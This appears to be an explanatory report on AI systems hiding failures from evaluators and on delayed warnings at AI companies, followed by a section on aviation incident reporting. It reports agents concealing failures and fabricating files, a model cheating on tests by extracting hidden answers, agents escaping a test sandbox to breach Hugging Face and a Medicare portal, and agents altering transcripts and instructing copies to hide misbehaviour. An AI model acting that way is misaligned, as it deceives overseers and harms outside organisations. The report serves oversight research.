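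Hidden tests for cheating, run on a fixed set of tasks before and after training, can provide an independent count of cheating, just as reviewing patients' charts gives a hospital an independent count of errors. The tests work only if they rely on evidence that the model can't choose or alter.

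## AI systems that hide failures from their evaluators

An AI agent often supplies the evidence people use to judge its work. A user who asks an agent to install a program may see only its final message and a log it helped write. If training rewards the agent based on what the user sees, it gets more reward for a failure she misses than for one she notices, even if nobody has penalised an error report.

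Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, and their choices serve as the error signal. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores the language model's outputs during training. Evaluators often have incomplete information, for example when they read an answer but not the web pages the model used to write it. Researchers call this partial observability.

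### What hiding a failure earns

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 per cent of its tasks, and an evaluator gives it one point for a success and none for a failure. If the agent leaves its error messages in the logs, it averages 0.6 points per task. If it deletes them, and the evaluator mistakes nine in ten of the hidden failures for successes, it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 points without completing any more tasks.

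The gain disappears if the evaluator knows that this agent hides its failures. A clean log from it then means success only 60 per cent of the time, so she scores every clean log at 0.6, and that becomes the agent's average. But she has to know which kind of agent wrote the log. If she marks down clean logs from every agent, an honest one loses more, because it also admits its failures:

| Evaluator | Honest agent's average | Hiding agent's average |
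|---|---|---|
| Takes nine in ten hidden failures for successes | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Knows which agent hides its failures | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Scores every clean log at 0.6, whoever wrote it | 0.36 | 0.60 |

General suspicion therefore lowers both scores and still rewards hiding.

### Concealed error messages

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of RLHF under partial observability. In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can add a short instruction to discard error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows neither success nor failure and looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

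The drivers alone are worth 1 point, both packages 11, and the drivers with a failed CUDA installation −4. Hiding the failure lowers the true value further, by an amount r that reflects how much the evaluator dislikes it. If she sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA, and thinks there is a probability p that it hides a failure, she values it at 1 − p(5 + r). That is better than an open failure whenever

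p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 5, a hidden failure is twice as far below stopping early as an open failure. Yet an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with 40 per cent probability values the silent log at −3, compared with −4 for a visible error message. Training will favour hiding until her suspicion reaches 50 per cent. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent's behaviour scores better because it leads evaluators to overrate the work.

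Evaluators can also underrate good work, and an agent may then give up value to prove what it has done. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Their second software example can produce either fault. An agent tries to install NumPy, a Python library, and by default a successful installation adds nothing to the log. A success is worth 5 points, a visible failure −1 and no attempt 0. The agent can print a long proof of success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Suppose that printing the proof lowers the score for a success by 1 point and that installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The agent then averages 2.6 points without the proof and 2 with it.

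Silence could mean that the installation succeeded quietly or that it was never attempted. If the evaluator thinks silence means success more than 40 per cent of the time, doing nothing scores more than 2 points, and training favours doing nothing. If she thinks it means success less often, training favours the wordy installation. She wants the quiet installation, but training never favours it, however often she thinks silence means success.

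### The general result

Lang and colleagues proved that these two faults cover every case in their model. If training produces the behaviour that looks best to the evaluators, and that behaviour is not truly the best, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behaviour. The proof rests on one equation:

apparent value − true value = average overrating − average underrating

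The trained behaviour looks at least as good as the best behaviour but is worth less, so its left side is larger. Its right side must also be larger, which means more overrating, less underrating or both. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator thinks silence means success 60 per cent of the time. Doing nothing then appears worth 3 points but is worth 0, while the quiet installation appears worth 1.4 but is worth 2.6.

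The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that evaluators tend to choose the run with the higher expected value, given what they believe happened. It assumes those beliefs depend only on the log and don't adjust to the agent's behaviour. It also assumes that the training process treats evaluators as though they saw everything, has unlimited comparisons and finds the highest-scoring behaviour. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator optimistic, so real people may do worse. The theorem also doesn't show how often the best-looking behaviour will differ from the best.

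A developer who knows what evaluators can't see can try to account for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, even unlimited feedback couldn't establish what the evaluator wanted. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard error messages, so the developer can't learn from the evaluator's choices how she values the difference.

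### Did training mislead real evaluators?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

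Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the reading task and from 47 to 70 per cent in another. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

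Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model scored arguments without seeing the passage. The model in training received such short extracts that 86 to 88 per cent of them lacked the information needed to answer. Training could therefore reward arguments for being persuasive but hardly ever for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent.

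They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defended their design by arguing that real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents, and that training software commonly cuts texts short. If so, the reading task demonstrates partial observability, because the reward came from a judge who couldn't see the passage. It is much weaker evidence about training in which the judge can see it. The programming result is less in doubt. The critics found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they would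 have been somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

### Agents that report success

More recent evidence concerns agents that take actions as well as answer questions. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from superiors. They gave 11 models 200 tasks of five kinds, each with an obstacle that made honest success impossible, and checked whether the agent's final report disclosed the problem. The instructions did not encourage lying, and the researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that it had made something up.

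| Obstacle | Average share of runs that concealed it | Range across models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | 63% | 28–98% | 28% | 63% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76% | 55–90% | 68% | 75% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 54% | 3–90% | 40% | 43% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30–98% | 55% | 73% |
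| The file to download doesn't exist | About 60% | 0–83% | 43% | 0% |

In the third row, concealment means that the agent used the other file without mentioning it. In the last two rows, some agents invented the missing documents, including medical records, saved them under the requested names and analysed them as though they had downloaded them. They did this in 22 per cent of runs without a download tool and about 45 per cent of runs in which the file didn't exist.

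These figures cover only tasks that agents failed, so the share of all tasks that end in a false report would be lower. For example, if an agent succeeds at 60 per cent of its tasks and conceals 63 per cent of its failures, about 70 per cent of its reports of success will be true. If it succeeds at 98 per cent of its tasks and conceals failures at the same rate, nearly 99 per cent of those reports will be true.

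GPT-5 concealed no failures when the file didn't exist. It often wrote a substitute file but consistently labelled the contents as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training that OpenAI designed to reduce deception. On the other four kinds of task, however, GPT-5 concealed more failures than the older GPT-4.1. A different judge should check GPT-5's score of zero, because GPT-5 judged all the results, including its own.

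Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of concealed failures fell from 88 to 48 per cent, from 95 to 73 per cent and from 88 to 53 per cent. Developers often impose fixed formats to make agents more reliable, but they may lose error reports as a result, much as a hospital loses information about causes when its incident form has no box for them.

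Concealment also fell when, in a separate test, the researchers told the same three models not to guess and to report any problem promptly. The share of failures the models hid dropped from 64 to 25 per cent for one, from 83 to 50 per cent for another and from 78 to 30 per cent for the third.

### Cheating on tests

An agent that cheats on a test gives its evaluator a false report of success. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the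 expected answer.

METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

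| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because cheating had undermined its own measurements, it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

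OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. OpenAI disclosed some of the same behaviour itself. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

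### Mistake, habit or concealment?

An agent that reports success after a failure may have made a mistake, such as misreading an error message. It may have a habit of producing answers that look finished because training rewarded them. Or it may be hiding the failure intentionally, choosing an action because it will keep the evaluator from finding out. The definitions used by Lang and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues cover all three cases, because they compare how well a task appears to have gone with how well it went. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, although both papers have the word "deceive" in their titles.

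Mistakes probably explain only some of Guo and colleagues' results. In one log, an agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", but the agent still gave a specific dose. An agent is also unlikely to accidentally write a document, save it under the requested name and then cite it as a source.

Most of their evidence is consistent with agents hiding failures out of habit. The researchers suggest that training puts more weight on looking helpful and complete than on admitting gaps, and that agents often treat a brief message such as "download failed" as a minor glitch. Habit would also explain why concealment fell so much when the models were given more room to answer or were asked directly to report problems. An agent determined to deceive would have less reason to respond to either change. Wen and colleagues' programming model probably acted out of habit too, since training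 had rewarded it for passing each problem's two simplest tests and evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

The clearest evidence of intentional concealment comes from incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such an instruction has no obvious purpose except to keep people from finding out. The incidents show that a current model sometimes acts to conceal misbehaviour, but not how often this happens or whether a model has intentions in the sense that a person does.

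An evaluator who sees only a false report can't tell whether it came from a mistake, a habit or intentional concealment, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer error messages should reduce mistakes, and better instructions and formats should weaken a habit. If an agent is hiding its failures intentionally, the evaluator needs evidence that the agent cannot alter.

### Tests that a model recognises

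METR also found that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results become a biased error signal. Volkswagen deliberately built this fault into its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and applied full pollution controls only during them.

Suppose a model hides 10 per cent of its failures in ordinary use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 1 per cent in tests it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate will be 5.5 per cent. If the next version recognises 90 per cent of them, the developer will see the rate fall by about two-thirds, to 1.9 per cent, even though the rate in ordinary use hasn't changed. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce random error but not this bias.

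Recognising a test can also bias results in the other direction. Sol's exploits targeted hidden tests and expected answers, which most ordinary work doesn't have, so its cheating rate may overstate the problem its users face. METR also thought the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. To measure the bias, a tester would have to give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare its behaviour. METR reported that Sol reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI had earlier warned that its training against covert actions may have made models better at recognising tests, but neither statement provides that comparison.

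METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. Monitoring that caught these problems would probably also catch more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

Evaluators need a second source of evidence to tell whether an AI system has improved or is hiding its failures, just as with the hospital ward whose reports had stopped. METR said that testing a model before release cannot provide this evidence, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

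GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months later, raised the problem METR had described, because it drew fewer flags than Sol but its reasoning was harder to monitor. The fall in its destructive actions was better evidence of improvement, but it was measured in simulated work, so Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

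## Warnings missed or delayed at AI companies

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, AI companies released a faulty model or let their agents break into other organisations' computers. A warning of such an error can fail at several points on the way to the person who could correct it:

- There is no sensor, because nobody has set up a test or alarm for that kind of error.
- A signal exists, perhaps in a log, but nobody reads it.
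- Somebody able to act reads the signal but gives more weight to other evidence.
- Somebody has the signal but passes it on late or not at all.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, writing after they knew what had gone wrong.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of people using ChatGPT each week as 500 million. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), supplies the dates:

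| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Automated tests and a trial with users go well. Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off. OpenAI decides to launch. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to users. |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI sees that the model is not behaving as expected. Late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. |
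| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its account of what it missed. |

Before the release began, the people who could have stopped it knew about the testers' unease, but they gave this signal less weight than other evidence. OpenAI also lacked a sensor for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests a model had to go through before release measured it.

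The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test. It compared versions by how people rated and used them, and OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The trial therefore judged the model by user approval, which training had already encouraged it to seek.

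Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and 80 per cent of both faulty and sound updates do well in a trial. A good result then leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones, their unease raises that chance to 25 per cent. A delay is then worthwhile if releasing a faulty update is more than three times as bad as holding back a sound one. A vague impression can therefore deserve more weight than a precise measurement if the measurement does not help distinguish faulty updates from sound ones.

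The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. No tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Each part of the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. OpenAI nevertheless called its decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence rests on judgement and the metrics look good. Nothing in its account suggests suppression, since the testers spoke up and the decision-makers considered their concerns.

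### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents reached the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages, and they also used that service as a message board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

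OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a series of earlier warnings:

| Date (2026) | Event or signal | Who knew at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages | Nobody identified | None |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team that saw some of this and some message-board activity | None described |
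| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders, who trace it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the collapse of the package service under the agents' traffic | Responders, who find that agents had taken administrator control | They take the service offline, and OpenAI rebuilds it and blocks the known routes |
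| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | Nobody identified | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody identified | None |
| 19 July | An alert concerns unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders | They start stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials link the test to Hugging Face | Responders, then Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |

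The first break-in at Hugging Face came about 46 days after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the June alert.

The team saw the message board in May and responders traced it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. The people who knew may have thought it was an oddity of training or assumed that somebody else had reported it. OpenAI's report does not explain why the leaders did not know, and it gives no sign that anyone withheld the information because it was unwelcome.

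In June the signal did reach people who could have recommended stopping the test, but they judged it less serious than it was. Their mistake was partly excusable, because a test that asks agents to exploit software is likely to set off security alarms even when it runs as planned, so most such alarms could be harmless. But the responders had also found agents exchanging messages and using the package service to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was in the plan. If a break-in at another company is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, a 1 per cent chance of a break-in is enough to justify stopping.

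Under a new rule at OpenAI, responders who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff must therefore show that it is safe to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt the night before the Challenger launch that they had to prove it was dangerous to proceed.

The July response was faster and more thorough, but it dealt with the route agents had used to reach the internet, not their reason for looking for one. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Many had tasks that they could not complete. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible, so the list of tasks that every model failed was an error signal. Repairing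 or removing those tasks might have greatly reduced the agents' incentive to cheat.

The delay also gave the behaviour time to grow. The research model trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later searched the recorded reasoning from one of the model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply during training, so a correction in May would have had less to undo than one in July.

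OpenAI found these patterns in records that it already had but that nobody was reading for much of this period. The company did monitor chains of thought, but mainly for coding by its own staff rather than for research. No human team could have read millions of transcripts, though a program could have searched them. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but the company improved its searches after learning what to look for, and the report does not give the number of false alarms that the same monitoring would have produced.

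### Who found the connection

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

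On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alarm flagged activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. This activity had played no part in the break-in, but responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own incident, and that one of OpenAI's addresses had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn what its agents had done. It found out partly because the agents had set off an alarm elsewhere and partly because Hugging Face had kept good records.

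OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their report is the best check on OpenAI's account of the agents, but it can't confirm the account of missed warnings, because OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

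The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters for monitoring because a search for copied answers would miss an agent studying the scorer.

The agents being tested tried to suppress error signals by altering their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had got their answers. METR found successful alterations, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that METR read. OpenAI added that the agents wrote openly about the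 attempts in their reasoning, and that it found little evidence of efforts to deceive human reviewers. The record does not show any attempt at suppression by the staff who handled the alerts.

METR acknowledged limits on its independence. It took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that the report mentioned any important omissions. It also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator who depends on an invitation faces a mild version of the messenger's problem described earlier.

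### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, between the first two warnings about the message board and the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way round the refusal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives most of the dates that followed:

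| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reads non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency | 89 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

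The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describes the effect as relatively minor in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But an agency can't judge how serious an intrusion is until it knows about it.

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare access in its records, but nobody there had looked for it. The company found it during a wider review of its agents' behaviour, which began after the Hugging Face breach. Without that breach, it might have found the access much later or never. The Australian side had no effective way to detect it either. At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the access "might not have been discovered" if his company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI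 grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI did not pass the signal on for the next 30 days. It then wrote to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave the hearing the same reason. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the access as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

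Both explanations are partly reasonable. A false report of a break-in would have wasted the agency's time and alarmed the public, and a mailbox for security flaws is a natural place to report one. But OpenAI did not need to finish its inquiry before sending a warning. A short message on 12 August, marked as unconfirmed, would have let the agency check its own logs and protect the portal while OpenAI investigated. Kwon accepted this, saying it is better to inform people even with partial information.

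The delay is hard to call suppression, because OpenAI reported an intrusion that the victim had not noticed and might never have noticed. The month's wait was still convenient for OpenAI. On 26 August, 15 days after discovering the Medicare access, it published its long report on the Hugging Face breach. That report does not mention Medicare. The omission may only reflect that the report covered a different incident, but it shows that readers cannot tell from a detailed disclosure of one failure whether a company knows of others.

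OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. Kwon told the hearing that this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. This is only one case, and Australian politicians were watching closely at the time, but it suggests that most of the 84 days were avoidable.

### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

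On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches had happened during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, three to four months before the disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta also reported break-ins by its models during pre-release testing.

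The time between a breach and its disclosure combines several delays. Anthropic may have taken three months to notice the April breach and then announced it at once, or it may have noticed early and spent the time investigating and informing the victims. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, but a slow announcement calls for a rule about when to tell people.

The most likely failure is that nobody read the signal. AI companies usually keep transcripts of evaluations. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that after the Hugging Face breach the company searched hundreds of millions of them for similar intrusions into Australian government websites (KBC). The timing of the July disclosure suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's trouble prompted Anthropic to look at old records in a new way. Classifying this as an unread signal should be treated as provisional because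 it is based on two dates.

Misconfiguration is a fair explanation for how such breaches begin. If a company sets its agents to attack practice targets but mistakenly leaves real systems within reach, an agent may attack a real organisation without trying to escape. Misconfiguration does not explain why an alarm failed to go off when the agent left the practice area. As with the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the people in charge were relying on a protection that was not working and had no warning that it had failed. These facts are not evidence that anybody at Anthropic concealed the breaches.

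### Comparing the timelines

| Case | First warning noticed by staff | From error to discovery | From discovery to correction or notice | Where the warning broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before release | 3 days | About 2 days | Outweighed by good metrics; no test for sycophancy |
| Hugging Face | About 46 days before the break-in | 9 days | Same day | Not passed to leaders in May; judged too minor to stop the test in June; training records unread |
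| Medicare portal | None known before the discovery | 54 days | 30 days | Records unread, then notice sent late |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Unclear | 91 to 120 days for the earliest breach, up to public disclosure | Included in the previous figure | Probably records unread |

How quickly an error was discovered depended largely on whom it affected. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could see within a weekend that something was wrong. Hugging Face's security staff noticed the attack and announced it. The Medicare portal was an old system holding statistics for researchers, and apparently nobody noticed an unusual visitor. A company that relies on complaints will therefore learn quickly about errors that annoy its customers, but slowly, if at all, about errors that affect other people's servers.

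OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble before the GPT-4o release and before the Hugging Face breach, so a better rule for acting on weak evidence would have helped more than extra monitoring. For the Medicare portal, even a perfect rule would have saved at most 30 of the 84 days, because nobody had any evidence to act on during the other 54.

### What public disclosures leave out

OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, it was spending more than half a million US dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of records with help from its own models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* says the review goes back to November 2025.

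The search found a hundred affected organisations, but the total depends on how many it missed. There would be about 111 if the search caught nine in ten, and 500 if it caught one in five. Even a program that reads every transcript can fail to recognise an intrusion. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that it looked and found no Australian cases doesn't establish that there were none.

The hospital method of comparing two independent lists would help, but the second list is very short. Victims could supply it if they reliably noticed intrusions, but the Medicare case suggests that some do not. Outsiders sometimes find incidents. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment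 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) shows that the acknowledgement came after press coverage. This was a gap in public disclosure, whatever the company knew internally, and it may have stayed silent for reasons ranging from embarrassment to a belief that the posts did little harm. Laws that require reporting could narrow such gaps, but only for incidents that somebody has found.

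Disclosures also leave out the warnings that companies handled well. When staff stop a test early and nothing happens, there is no victim to inform and little reason to publish a report. Companies also don't usually publish the alerts that staff ignored without harm. The decision of 27 June looks careless partly because of what followed. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts its responders saw that year. If they saw 500 and all the others were harmless, their judgement was understandable, though the rule they worked under was still too lax. If they saw three, it was a much worse mistake.

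## Methods for protecting error signals

A method for protecting error signals has to fit the reason the signals are being lost. A nurse who hides a wrong dose because she fears for her job needs protection from punishment. That protection would not have helped FirstEnergy's operators, whose alarm software had stopped, or OpenAI, which had records of its agent's Medicare access that nobody was reading.

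### Confidential reporting

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

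The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. According to General Aviation News (2012), the programme received no reports. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, so anyone who reported a mistake was admitting it to the agency that could punish them. In April 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began to collect the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023.

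Pilots who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) write their name and address on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may telephone the pilot with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing, remove anything else that could identify the pilot and destroy the original report. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension on a pilot who filed within ten days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

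These exceptions answer much of the objection that confidentiality shields wrongdoing, because filing a report does not protect a pilot who broke the rules on purpose. A careless pilot with a clean record still escapes a penalty, which the FAA accepts in return for learning about the mistake.

The jump from no reports to 400 a month suggests that it matters who receives them, though one change in one country is limited evidence. In two European cases, reporting fell after protection disappeared. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996 (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident in which a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing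 the runway. The court found some blame but imposed no punishment, yet controllers' incident reports still fell by 50 per cent, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

Denmark restored confidentiality in 2001 and protected people from prosecution based on their own reports. Over the next two years flight safety reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The same law made reporting compulsory, so the rise can't be attributed to protection alone. The paper doesn't give the baseline year. If it was 1998, when reports had halved, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them back to only about 88 per cent of the 1996 level.

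The Danish reports revealed that aircraft and vehicles were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. In response, the authority began a campaign in 2002. Cases involving private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The rise may only mean that more pilots reported. The later fall is more likely to reflect a real change, because the authority still averaged about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so pilots had not generally stopped reporting.

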